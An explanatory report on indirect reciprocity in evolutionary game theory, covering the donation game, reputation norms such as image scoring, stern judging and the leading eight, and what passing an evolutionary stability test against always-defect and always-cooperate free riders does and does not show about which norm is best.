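# Evolutionary stability against free riders in indirect reciprocity: what it shows about social norms and what it leaves open

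## What are indirect reciprocity, social norms and evolutionary stability?

In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. A person who gives money to a stranger she will never meet again can therefore gain from it, provided that other people hear of the gift and treat her better as a result. In direct reciprocity, the same two people return each other's favours over repeated meetings. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) describes the usual experiment, in which each player starts with some money and gets repeated chances to give part of it to another player, who will never be able to give anything back. Many players become more than twice as likely to give when they know that later partners will learn what they did. Some keep giving even when nobody will hear of it, so reputation is a strong motive but not the only one. Reputation also matters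 on eBay, where members rate each other after a sale and strangers look at the totals before they buy.

Theorists want to know which ways of judging other people can sustain this kind of helping in a population whose members copy whatever behavior benefits them most.

### The donation game

Most of the theory uses a simple model called the donation game, which randomly pairs two members of a large population as donor and recipient. The donor can help, which costs her c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, which changes nobody's payoff. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in its typical simulations. With those values, if two people meet once in each role, a player earns the following:

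| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 5 | 0 |

Refusing earns a player 1 more than helping, whatever the partner does. But two players earn 4 each if both help and nothing if both refuse. In models of indirect reciprocity, everyone plays many such games but never meets the same partner twice, so the victim of a refusal cannot retaliate. Only third parties can retaliate, and they need a way to know whom to refuse.

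### Reputations and norms

Models of indirect reciprocity use reputations, and most allow just two, good and bad. In these models, a social norm has two parts. The assessment rule determines whether a donor becomes good or bad after an action. The action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved. A player who helps good recipients and refuses bad ones is called a discriminator. In some studies, including one by Yamamoto and colleagues, every player uses the discriminator's action rule and only the assessment rule varies.

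Theorists classify assessment rules by how much information the observer uses. A first-order rule considers only the donor's action, so there are two situations to judge and 4 possible rules. A second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, which makes four situations and 16 rules. A third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation, which makes eight situations and 256 rules. Combining these 256 with the 16 action rules that depend on both players' reputations gives 4,096 norms, from which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa picked out a much-studied group, the leading eight. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) studied games where both players act at once and also let the assessment depend on the partner's action, which gives 1,048,576 norms.

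A second-order norm can be written as four letters, each G (good) or B (bad), that show how a donor is judged for helping a good recipient, helping a bad one, refusing a good one and refusing a bad one, in that order. Four of the sixteen possible codes come up often.

| Norm | Code | Helps a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Other labels |
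|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | GGBB | good | good | bad | bad | IS, SC |
| Simple standing | GGBG | good | good | bad | good | SS, ST, L3 |
| Stern judging | GBBG | good | bad | bad | good | SJ, L6 |
| Shunning | GBBB | good | bad | bad | bad | SH |

The four norms agree about donors who meet good recipients. They differ only about donors who meet bad ones, where they cover every possible pair of verdicts on helping and refusing. If everyone thinks Ben is bad and Anna is paired with him as a donor, she must help him to be judged good under image scoring and refuse him under stern judging, while under simple standing she can do either. Under shunning she is judged bad whatever she does, because chance paired her with Ben, and Nowak and Sigmund call that norm "grossly unfair". In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who named stern judging, attribute its success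 to its lack of ambiguity, with implacable punishment and prompt forgiveness.

If Anna is a discriminator, she refuses Ben. Under simple standing or stern judging, she is then judged good because her refusal was justified. Under image scoring or shunning, she is judged bad, and the next discriminator who meets her will refuse her and become bad too. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that a judgment based only on the action, as in image scoring, cannot distinguish punishing a bad recipient from exploiting a good one.

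It is unclear how far real people make that separation. In experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, players who had justifiably refused a defector tended to give more in the next round, apparently because they expected others to hold the refusal against them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) also describes the evidence on justified punishment as mixed.

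### Mistakes and disagreements

If everyone starts out good, everyone is a discriminator and nobody makes a mistake, then nobody becomes bad, and an outsider could not tell the four norms apart. The differences appear when people make mistakes. An implementation error occurs when a donor means to help but fails to, perhaps for lack of resources. A perception error occurs when an observer misperceives the donor's action. An assessment error occurs when an observer assigns the opposite reputation to the one the norm requires.

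Perception and assessment errors can have different effects. Under shunning, an observer who mistakes Anna's refusal to help Ben for help still judges her bad, because both actions lead to the same verdict. An assessment error would make her good. Papers also use these terms differently. Yamamoto and colleagues use "error in perception" for an error that flips the verdict, which this report calls an assessment error.

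In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) set the rates of implementation and assessment error at 2 percent each. A donor who intends to help a good recipient then gets a good reputation if she helps and is assessed correctly, or if both errors occur and cancel out. This happens with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, so roughly one well-meant act in 25 gives the donor a bad reputation.

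How much harm a mistaken judgement does depends on who shares it. Under public assessment, everyone has the same opinion of each person, as if one observer watched every donor and broadcast the verdict, so even a wrong verdict causes no disagreement. Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own opinions. Suppose Carla mistakenly thinks Ben is bad, while Anna thinks he is good and helps him. If Carla follows stern judging, she now thinks Anna is bad too, so one error has produced two disagreements. Kawakatsu and colleagues describe how this can make proper behaviour look unjustified, so that reputations decay and cooperation eventually collapses. They also study an intermediate arrangement in which members of a group agree with one another but not necessarily with other groups.

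Whether assessment is public or private matters when comparing results. Glynatsi et al. and Peña et al. assume public reputations, while Yamamoto et al. give each simulated individual a private list of opinions.

### What evolutionary stability means

Researchers usually judge a norm using evolutionary game theory, which assumes only that successful strategies spread through inheritance or imitation, not that anyone is rational. In 1972 the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare mutant can invade once nearly everyone uses it.

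The formal definition compares payoffs. Let π(S, M) be the payoff to a player who uses strategy S against one who uses M. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets it out, S is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy M:

1. π(S, S) ≥ π(M, S)
2. If π(S, S) = π(M, S), then π(S, M) > π(M, M)

When S is common, almost every encounter is with an S player, so the first condition requires that mutants do no better than residents in those encounters. If mutants and residents do equally well in them, the rare encounters with mutants determine which does better overall, so the second condition requires that residents do better in those.

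In the donation game in the payoff table above, always-defect is an ESS when there are no reputations. Residents earn 0 against each other and a mutant who helps earns −1, so always-defect meets the first condition and the second isn't needed. Always-cooperate is not an ESS, because residents earn 4 and a mutant defector earns 5. Even with reputations, a good name brings no reward where nobody helps, and Glynatsi and colleagues show that universal defection remains an ESS under every assessment rule.

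The encyclopedia illustrates the second condition with a different game, in which two players of strategy X earn 2 each and players in every other pairing earn 1 each. A lone X mutant among Y players earns 1, the same as the residents, so the first condition holds with equality. But two X mutants can meet and earn 2 each, while a Y player who meets an X earns only 1. Y therefore fails the second condition, and X can spread even when it starts out rare.

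Evolutionary stability protects against small invasions. An ESS can be defined equivalently as a strategy with an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which any group of mutants earns less than the residents. A larger group may still succeed. In models with reputations, the payoff π is an average over many rounds after reputations have settled. Glynatsi and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition than the textbook one, requiring every rare deviation to earn strictly less than the resident strategy.

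### Two kinds of free rider

The two mutants that matter most to a population of discriminators are the always-defect player (ALLD), who accepts help but never gives any, and the always-cooperate player (ALLC), who helps everyone, including bad recipients. Discriminators deter defection by refusing to help defectors, and under image scoring each refusal harms their own reputation. ALLC is also a free rider, because she benefits from the deterrence without contributing to it. In models where only the assessment rule varies, these two mutants correspond to the norms ALLB (BBBB), whose followers think everyone is bad and so help nobody, and ALLG (GGGG), whose followers think everyone is good and so help everyone.

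The generous free rider is dangerous because she is hard to tell from a resident. With b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, discriminators and always-cooperate players all have good names and all earn 4, in whatever proportions they mix. The first ESS condition then holds only as an equality, and the second fails because it requires a strict advantage. Always-cooperate players can therefore become more common by chance, and Nowak and Sigmund explain that once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. A rare defector whom all discriminators refuse gets 5 from each always-cooperate player she meets, so she averages 5y if such players make up a share y of the population. This exceeds the residents' 4 when y is above 80 percent.

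Peña and colleagues treat resistance to ALLD and resistance to ALLC as separate tests. They observe that in a population where almost everyone is good, an ALLC mutant differs from a discriminator mainly by helping the few who are bad. Whether the mutant spreads depends on how much this extra help reduces its payoff and how it affects its reputation.

### Following a population over time

An ESS test assumes that nearly everyone already uses the strategy being tested. To see how a mixed population changes, theorists often use replicator dynamics, in which a strategy grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If f is a strategy's share, Π its payoff and Π̄ the average payoff, then df/dt = f(Π − Π̄). Suppose a share x of the population always helps and the rest always defect. Helpers earn 5x − 1, defectors earn 5x, and the average is 4x, so dx/dt = −x(1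 − x). This is negative for any mixture, so helpers dwindle toward zero from any starting mixture. When discriminators are added, the outcome depends on the rule for assessing reputations. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, found that under simple standing, stern judging or shunning, the population ends up either all discriminators or all defectors, depending on its initial mix. Under image scoring, it drifts among mixtures of discriminators and unconditional helpers until defectors take over.

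Replicator dynamics describe an infinitely large population, where luck averages out. In a small population luck matters, and the useful quantity is the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over the whole population. It depends on how people copy each other. In the simulations of Kawakatsu and colleagues, which have 50 players, a player adopts another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), where d is the other's payoff minus her own and w is the strength of selection. She is less likely to copy a player who is worse off, but she sometimes does. With w = 0.01, b = 5, c = 1 and payoffs averaged over opponents, a lone defector among 49 unconditional helpers takes over about 2.6 percent of the time, and a lone helper among 49 defectors about 1.5 percent. A mutation with no effect on payoffs would take over 2 percent of the time. So a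 small population can abandon even an ESS by chance, and the two ESS conditions don't measure how often this happens.

Most work on indirect reciprocity has nonetheless relied on stability analysis, which tests whether free riders can invade a population that already follows a given norm. Yamamoto and colleagues instead let all 16 second-order norms compete and then removed them one at a time. They remarked that stability analysis had not shown which norms are superior or how a population reaches cooperation. If they are right, a norm can pass the test without our knowing whether it is better than the others that pass, or how a population of defectors could have come to adopt it.

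## How is a norm tested against free riders, and what does passing show?

### The dispute over image scoring

Theorists developed the test while arguing about image scoring. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. Each player helps only recipients whose score reaches her own threshold. In one simulation, 100 players met in 125 random pairs per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, so they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as she had refused.

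This cooperation did not last once one offspring in a thousand adopted a random strategy. Discriminators displaced defectors, players who helped everyone gradually replaced the discriminators, and then defectors came back. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the players who helped everyone. Cooperation also depended on how many players saw each act. With about ten observers per act, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population over time in groups of 20, but 18 percent in groups of 100.

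Nowak and Sigmund then solved a simpler version with two scores, in which a player's reputation depends only on her last act as a donor (the norm coded GGBB). In this version, discriminators can resist defectors only if q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know the score of more than one recipient in five. Even if everyone knows everyone's score, a generation must also last more than 1.5 rounds on average, so that defectors have time to be refused help because of their bad reputations.

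These conditions concern only one mutant, the defector. In the same paper, Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that a discriminator who refuses a low scorer "pays for this by having his own score reduced". If Anna refuses Ben because he is bad, she saves 1 but looks like a defector to the next person who meets her, and may lose help worth 5. She would do better to help Ben, so discriminators have a reason to stop discriminating.

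In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) with the same conclusion. Errors matter because they give some residents a bad reputation, so discriminators have to refuse to help them even when there are no defectors.

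Panchanathan and Boyd found that a strategy based on standing is evolutionarily stable despite errors. The idea comes from the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book, *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare*. A player in good standing loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, and regains it by helping. If Ben is in bad standing, Anna can refuse him and keep her good standing, but observers must know his standing as well as her action.

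### The test, step by step

In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) describe the test for public reputations as a comparison of two payoffs. Suppose a large population of discriminators uses simple standing, with b = 5 and c = 1. Observers assign the wrong reputation 2 percent of the time, and nobody makes any other mistake.

The calculation begins with h*, the share of residents who are good once reputations have settled. A resident gets a new reputation every time she acts as a donor. If p is her chance of a good one after meeting a good recipient, and r is her chance after meeting a bad one, then

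h* = h*p + (1 − h*)r

Under simple standing, helping a good recipient and refusing a bad one both deserve a good reputation, so p, r and h* are all 0.98. Under third-order norms, the chances also depend on the donor's own reputation, so the equation becomes quadratic. As long as observers sometimes make assessment errors, the quadratic has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and the population reaches it from any starting point.

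Now add a single mutant. Reputations are public and she is only one person among many, so she cannot change how the population judges anyone. She can only act differently. There are 16 action rules, so the residents' rule faces 15 possible mutants. Let H* be the share of time that a mutant is good. Nearly everyone she meets is a resident, so a share h* of her recipients are good. An always-defect mutant gets a good reputation with probability 0.02 after refusing a good recipient and 0.98 after refusing a bad one. For her,

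H* = 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

Simple standing counts helping a bad recipient as good. An always-cooperate mutant therefore gets a good reputation with probability 0.98 whoever she meets, so her H* is also 0.98.

Residents help a mutant whenever she is good, so H* is also the probability that she receives b. Her own action rule determines how often she pays c. For one turn as recipient and one as donor, the payoffs are:

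| Player | Share of time good | Receives help | Gives help | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident discriminator | 98% | 98% | 98% | 3.92 |
| Always-defect mutant | 3.92% | 3.92% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Always-cooperate mutant | 98% | 98% | 100% | 3.90 |

Both mutants earn less than the residents. The always-cooperate mutant earns only 0.02 less, because she helps the 2 percent of recipients who are bad. For simple standing to be an ESS, the other 13 mutants must also earn less than the residents.

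### The value of a good name

Glynatsi and colleagues proved a theorem that replaces the 15 comparisons with four, one for each combination of a good or bad donor and a good or bad recipient. Each comparison is between how well off the donor would be if she helped and if she refused. If the residents' action is strictly better in all four situations, no mutant can outperform them, because a mutant's action rule differs from theirs only in one or more of these situations.

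Helping costs c and may improve the donor's chance of a good reputation. Let R(help) and R(refuse) be her chances of a good reputation after each action, with errors taken into account. Let Δv be the long-term value of a good name, meaning how much more a player who is good now can expect to earn in total than one who is bad now. The theorem is that a norm is an ESS if and only if these conditions hold:

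- In every situation where residents help, [R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv > c.
- In every situation where residents refuse, [R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv < c.

Earlier exact results, including those of Murase and Hilbe, covered norms that produce full cooperation when errors are vanishingly rare. This theorem covers any error rate and any level of cooperation. It applies even to universal defection, where Δv is zero and refusing is therefore the best reply in every situation.

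For discriminators under a second-order norm, Δv is exactly b. Suppose Anna is good and Ben is bad, but they are otherwise alike. Each time they are recipients, Anna gets b and Ben gets nothing. This difference lasts only until they next act as donors, because under a second-order norm a donor's new reputation doesn't depend on her old one. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average she is a recipient once before she is next a donor. Anna's good reputation therefore earns her b more than Ben, on average. The number of good residents doesn't affect this result, because good and bad residents discriminate in the same way.

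Third-order norms can make a good reputation worth more or less than b, because bad donors may act differently from good ones and so incur different costs, and because a bad reputation may last beyond a player's next turn as a donor. Under a norm called staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps her current reputation, so a bad reputation can last longer. With b = 5 and assessment errors of 2 percent, the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues gives a good reputation a value, Δv, of about 5.10.

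### Why image scoring fails

With Δv = b, the four second-order norms introduced earlier are easy to test. The table uses b = 5, c = 1 and assessment errors of 2 percent. Its middle columns give the reputational value of helping, [R(help) − R(refuse)] × b. Discriminators are stable only if this value is above the cost of helping, 1, when the recipient is good and below it when the recipient is bad.

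| Norm | Value of helping a good recipient | Value of helping a bad recipient | ESS? | Residents who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 4.8 | 4.8 | No | 50% |
| Simple standing | 4.8 | 0 | Yes | 98% |
| Stern judging | 4.8 | −4.8 | Yes | 98% |
| Shunning | 4.8 | 0 | Yes | 50% |

Image scoring fails because it rewards help equally whoever receives it. If μ is the rate of assessment errors, helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, whether the recipient is good or bad. Discriminators then need (1 − 2μ)b > c for helping the good to be worthwhile and (1 − 2μ)b < c for refusing the bad to be worthwhile, and no values satisfy both. Adding the other kinds of error changes both conditions in the same way, so the contradiction remains. The argument applies to every first-order norm, since none takes the recipient into account. For discriminators to be stable,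 observers must know something about whom the donor helped or refused.

Under image scoring, a discriminator has a 98 percent chance of being judged good after meeting a good recipient and a 2 percent chance after meeting a bad one. The equation for h* then gives one half, as it does for any positive rate of assessment error. Residents therefore help each other only half the time, for an average payoff of 2. An always-cooperate mutant is judged good 98 percent of the time and gets 3.90, nearly twice as much, so selection favours it. Without errors, the mutant would only have tied with the residents and spread by chance, as in the 1998 simulations.

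Generous Scoring, a milder version of image scoring, can restore the tie. Observers always approve of help but also excuse some refusals at random. Glynatsi and colleagues show that if observers excuse the right share of refusals, helping and refusing yield the same payoff in every situation. With the numbers used here, that share is about 79 percent. Every mutant then earns exactly what the residents earn, so Generous Scoring is not an ESS and other strategies can still drift in.

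A norm can pass this test without sustaining much cooperation, so anyone looking for cooperative norms must also check the level of cooperation. In the table, Shunning passes even though half of its followers are bad at any time and they earn only 2. An always-cooperate mutant among them earns 1.5, because she pays to help bad recipients and gains nothing from it. As Glynatsi and colleagues note, the ESS conditions restrict how much helping changes a donor's reputation but not how good reputations are overall, so stable norms can have almost any level of cooperation.

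### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, applied both requirements to all 4,096 third-order norms. A norm had to be an ESS, and cooperation had to stay high even though donors sometimes failed to help as intended and the public sometimes received a false report. Eight norms passed, and these became known as the leading eight. (Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout a norm changes nothing about how people behave, so theorists count the two versions as one.)

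In all eight norms, both good and bad donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones. The norms also agree on five verdicts. Anyone who helps a good recipient is judged good, anyone who refuses one is judged bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. That leaves three verdicts open, with two options each, which is why there are eight norms.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
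|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. When two bad players meet, the donor benefits from helping only if helping would make her good and refusing would leave her bad. Of the eight norms, only simple standing and stern judging are second-order, because only they judge good and bad donors alike.

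Ohtsuki and Iwasa first described what the eight norms share in terms of two features: people should earn a good name by helping the good and lose it by refusing them, and they should earn a good name by refusing the bad. In a second paper, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, concluded that successful norms are nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Later papers usually list four principles, and Murase and Hilbe's derivation shows why each is there:

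1. **Maintenance of cooperation.** Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Nearly everyone must be good for this to produce near-complete cooperation. If many people were bad, cooperation could be near complete only if donors helped them too, and then defectors could invade.
2. **Identification of defectors.** A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. Otherwise she would save c and lose nothing.
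3. **Justified punishment.** Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good. If they helped instead, a bad name would carry no penalty, since nearly everyone a bad player meets is good.
4. **Apology and forgiveness.** A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. Without a way back, every error would do lasting damage.

Justified punishment also stops bad reputations from spreading. On average, a bad player is a recipient once before she next acts as a donor and can redeem herself. If whoever refuses her becomes bad, as under image scoring, each bad player creates one new bad player, on average, by the time she recovers, so the number of bad players never falls back toward zero. If the refuser stays good instead, the damage from an error ends when the bad player recovers.

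### The secondary sixteen

Murase and Hilbe found another group of norms that sustain near-complete cooperation, which they named the secondary sixteen. Under the leading eight, a bad player must help a good recipient to become good again, whereas under the secondary sixteen she refuses to help a good recipient and observers still judge her good. Under Forgiver, the simplest of these norms, a donor becomes bad only if she is good and refuses to help someone good. She becomes good again on her next turn as a donor, whatever she does.

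The secondary sixteen need a larger benefit than the leading eight because a bad name hurts a player less under these norms. When errors are rare, a good player still receives b that a bad one misses, but the bad player saves c by refusing the next person she meets. A good name is therefore worth b − c rather than b. Helping a good recipient is worthwhile only if b − c > c, so b must be more than twice c. The leading eight need only b > c. If b is 5 and c is 3, for example, the leading eight can sustain helping but the secondary sixteen cannot.

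Murase and Hilbe also checked every norm by computer and found no others, even at higher ratios of b to c. Their result holds for norms that give definite verdicts and change only the donor's reputation.

### What a norm proves by passing

A norm that passes shows that cooperation between strangers can persist without kinship, repeated meetings or a central authority to punish defectors, even when reputations are as crude as a single label and people make mistakes. The residents can also withstand more than the two free riders, because a rare mutant earns less than they do whatever rule she uses to decide whom to help. Simple standing achieves this with μ at 2 percent whenever b exceeds c by more than about 4 percent.

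Which features a norm needs depends on which norms the search includes. All 24 of the norms that sustain near-complete cooperation allow justified punishment, meaning that good donors can refuse bad recipients without losing their good name. The secondary sixteen do so without apology when b is large enough. Even justified punishment becomes unnecessary if an encounter can change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Murase and Hilbe examined 524,800 distinct norms of this kind and found 2,944 that sustain near-complete cooperation. Under 384 of these, a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever she does. This would be as unfair as shunning, except that the recipient she refuses becomes good, so the number of bad players does not grow. Players can still regain a good name when they next meet a good recipient, either by helping (128 norms, which require b to be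 more than twice c) or by refusing, as in the secondary sixteen (256 norms, which require b to be more than three times c).

It is less clear whether real people use a norm that would pass. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) found that people judged justified refusals in everyday scenarios as neither good nor bad, and concluded that they depart from the theory, which requires such refusals to count as good. The gap may be smaller than it looks if withholding judgement means leaving a person's reputation as it was. People would then be treating donors who meet bad recipients exactly as the staying norm does, and staying is one of the leading eight. If withholding judgement instead means giving the person a third, neutral reputation, models with only two reputations cannot represent it, and their results may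 not apply.

The test is more reliable for ruling norms out, at least when reputations are public. Image scoring is ruled out because its incentives are contradictory, and shunning because it produces little cooperation. But if errors are rare and b = 5 and c = 1, as in the examples here, the leading eight and the secondary sixteen all pass.

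## Why can this test not say which norm is best?

Anyone who prefers one of these 24 norms to another, say stern judging to simple standing, needs a further reason. A norm could be better than another in several senses:

- It is stable when common, so that no rare mutant does as well as the residents.
- It is more cooperative, so that residents help each other more often and earn more.
- It is stable over more conditions, such as lower ratios of b to c or higher error rates.
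- It is costlier to deviate from, so that mutants fall further behind the residents.
- It can invade when rare, so that a few followers do well among defectors or among people with another norm.
- It is the most frequent norm in the long run, after many generations of mutation and imitation.

The ESS test shows only whether a norm is stable when it is common. Theorists have also used the same calculations to compare norms by how much cooperation they sustain, the range of conditions under which they are stable, and how much payoff a deviator loses. But because the test starts with a population that already follows the norm, these calculations cannot show whether the norm could spread when rare or how common it would be in the long run.

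### Four norms against a defector

The test does little to distinguish the four second-order norms introduced earlier. Suppose reputations are public, all residents are discriminators, b = 5 and c = 1. Observers assign the wrong reputation 1 percent of the time (μ = 0.01), and nobody makes any other mistake.

An always-defect mutant behaves differently from a discriminator only when she meets a good recipient, since both refuse bad ones. The discriminator pays c and gets a good reputation with probability 1 − μ. The mutant pays nothing and gets one with probability μ. All four norms give the same verdicts on donors who meet good recipients, so under each of them her refusal lowers her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. A good reputation is worth b to her, so the refusal costs her (1 − 2μ)b and saves her c. She meets a good recipient in a share h* of her turns as a donor, where h* is the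 share of residents who are good. Her disadvantage, for one turn as recipient and one as donor, is therefore

h* × [(1 − 2μ)b − c]

This is positive whenever b/c is above 1/(1 − 2μ), which is 1.02 here. All four norms have this threshold, even image scoring, which is not an ESS.

The four populations nonetheless differ greatly in how often residents help each other. The rate is 99 percent under simple standing and stern judging, but only 50 percent under shunning and image scoring. Someone who knew only that a norm keeps defectors out could not tell how often residents help each other under it.

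The size of the defector's disadvantage depends on h*. It is 3.86 under simple standing and stern judging and 1.95 under the other two norms, where residents also earn about half as much. Under all four norms, the defector loses 97.5 percent of what residents earn, so its disadvantage differs between norms only in absolute terms.

Simple standing and stern judging give identical results here on either scale. They assign different reputations only to a donor who helps a bad recipient, and neither discriminators nor defectors ever do that. Under both norms, residents earn 3.96 and the defector earns 0.099.

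### Four norms against an unconditional helper

An always-cooperate mutant does help bad recipients, so she can reveal the disagreement. She behaves differently from a discriminator only when she meets a bad recipient, which happens in a share 1 − h* of her turns as a donor. Let D be the amount by which helping a bad recipient raises a donor's chance of a good reputation. Her disadvantage is then

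(1 − h*) × (c − D × b)

Under simple standing and shunning, D is zero because helping and refusing a bad recipient lead to the same verdict, so each act of help lowers her payoff by 1. Under stern judging, D is −0.98, so she also loses reputation worth 4.9, for a total loss of 5.9. Under image scoring, D is 0.98, so she has a net gain of 3.9 each time.

| Norm | How often residents help | Residents earn | ALLD earns | ALLC earns | Residents' margin over ALLD | Residents' margin over ALLC |
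|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 99% | 3.96 | 0.099 | 3.95 | 3.861 | 0.01 |
| Stern judging | 99% | 3.96 | 0.099 | 3.901 | 3.861 | 0.059 |
| Shunning | 50% | 2 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.5 |
| Image scoring | 50% | 2 | 0.05 | 3.95 | 1.95 | −1.95 |

Image scoring necessarily fails the test. Of the three stable norms, shunning has the largest margin over ALLC but produces the least cooperation. Half the people in a shunning population have a bad reputation at any time, so an ALLC mutant, who helps everyone, wastes her help on half of her recipients. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient lowers her payoff almost six times as much, but she meets one only once in a hundred turns.

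A large margin over ALLC can therefore be a sign that many people in the population have bad reputations. Both norms also score better on this measure when their followers make more assessment errors. If the error rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, the margin rises from 0.01 to 0.1 under simple standing and from 0.059 to 0.5 under stern judging, while residents' own payoff falls from 3.96 to 3.6.

### What a margin is worth

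In an infinite population, any positive margin is enough to make a rare mutant disappear, and a larger one only speeds this up. In a small population, the size of the margin matters more because chance plays a part. Under the copying rule described earlier, with the strength of selection w set to 1, a resident who compares herself with a lone ALLC mutant copies the mutant with probability 49.8 percent under simple standing, 48.5 percent under stern judging and 37.8 percent under shunning. With equal payoffs, the probability would be 50 percent. Simple standing thus gives almost no protection against the slow spread of unconditional helpers, who make a population vulnerable to defectors. Stern judging gives a little more, which is a real advantage, but by the same reasoning shunning would be the best of the three.

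The ranking changes again when the comparison includes all the mutants. Glynatsi and colleagues compared simple standing with stern judging by averaging the payoffs of all 15 mutant action rules. They set the rates of implementation, perception and assessment error at 10 percent each and the benefit b at 1, and tried costs of 0.2 and 0.6. At both costs, mutants fell further behind residents under stern judging.

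With the numbers used in the table above, the same kind of average gives a loss of about 2.09 under stern judging, 1.90 under simple standing and 1.47 under shunning. Shunning drops from first to last because 12 of the 15 mutants sometimes refuse good recipients, and those refusals add up to a larger loss where more people are good. The average weights all mutants equally, although nothing in the test makes them equally likely to appear. If most mutants were unconditional helpers, shunning would rank first again.

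### The range of conditions

Another way to compare stable norms is to ask how low b/c can fall, or how high error rates can rise, before they stop being stable. Glynatsi and colleagues found that simple standing and stern judging tie exactly. If μ is the rate of assessment errors, e the rate at which intended help fails and m the rate at which observers mistake refusal for help, both norms are stable when

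b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − m)]

With all three rates at 10 percent, b must exceed 1.54 times c. Many studies had found stern judging the most successful of the leading eight in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that the range of conditions cannot explain its advantage over simple standing. They suggest the reason may be that mutants lose more on average against stern judging.

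Staying (L7) had the widest range of any norm in the calculations. The formulas can also be used to compare the range of each of the eight norms with its level of cooperation. The next table assumes assessment errors of 10 percent and no other mistakes.

| Norms | b/c must be above | How often residents help |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 1.28 | 91% |
| L3 to L6 | 1.25 | 90% |
| L7, L8 | 1.14 | 89% |

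The norms that are stable over more conditions produce less cooperation. Under L7 and L8, a bad player who meets another bad player usually stays bad. This makes a good reputation worth more, so players have reason to protect it even when b is only slightly above c. But it also means that more players are bad at any given time. Under L1 and L2, bad players help each other, which adds some cooperation but makes a bad reputation less of a punishment.

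These differences are small, and they shrink as errors become rarer. With assessment errors of 1 percent, the thresholds are 1.02 for L1 to L6 and 1.01 for L7 and L8, and residents help about 99 percent of the time under all eight norms. For a population with b/c = 5, these differences give little reason to choose one norm over another. Other stability tests may not separate the eight norms either. In the model of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, where players adjust their behaviour by learning, all eight are stable if γ > c/b and players can always see each other's reputations. Here γ measures how much learners care about future payoffs. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be above 0.2 for every one of the eight norms.

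Judging (L8) does best under a different definition of robustness. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, gave each person their own rate of assessment error, between zero and one half, and let people keep private opinions. They studied how a person's error rate affects their payoff when everyone follows the same norm. They concluded that judging offers the best protection from assessment errors among the leading eight because error-prone people fare badly under it. In their simulations with 100 people, judging was also the only one of the eight under which careless people thought better of others than careful people did. A careless person would therefore help more often and give up more payoff by doing so. Although judging may be the best of the eight at discouraging carelessness, it also produces the least cooperation when opinions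 are private.

### Norms that also judge recipients

Cooperation and robustness conflict more when an encounter can change the recipient's reputation. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied public norms under which observers update the donor's reputation with probability q and the recipient's with probability 1 − q. They found 512 norms that are stable and keep cooperation nearly complete if errors are rare and the benefit b is large enough. Each combines the rules for judging donors from one of the leading eight norms with a set of rules for judging recipients.

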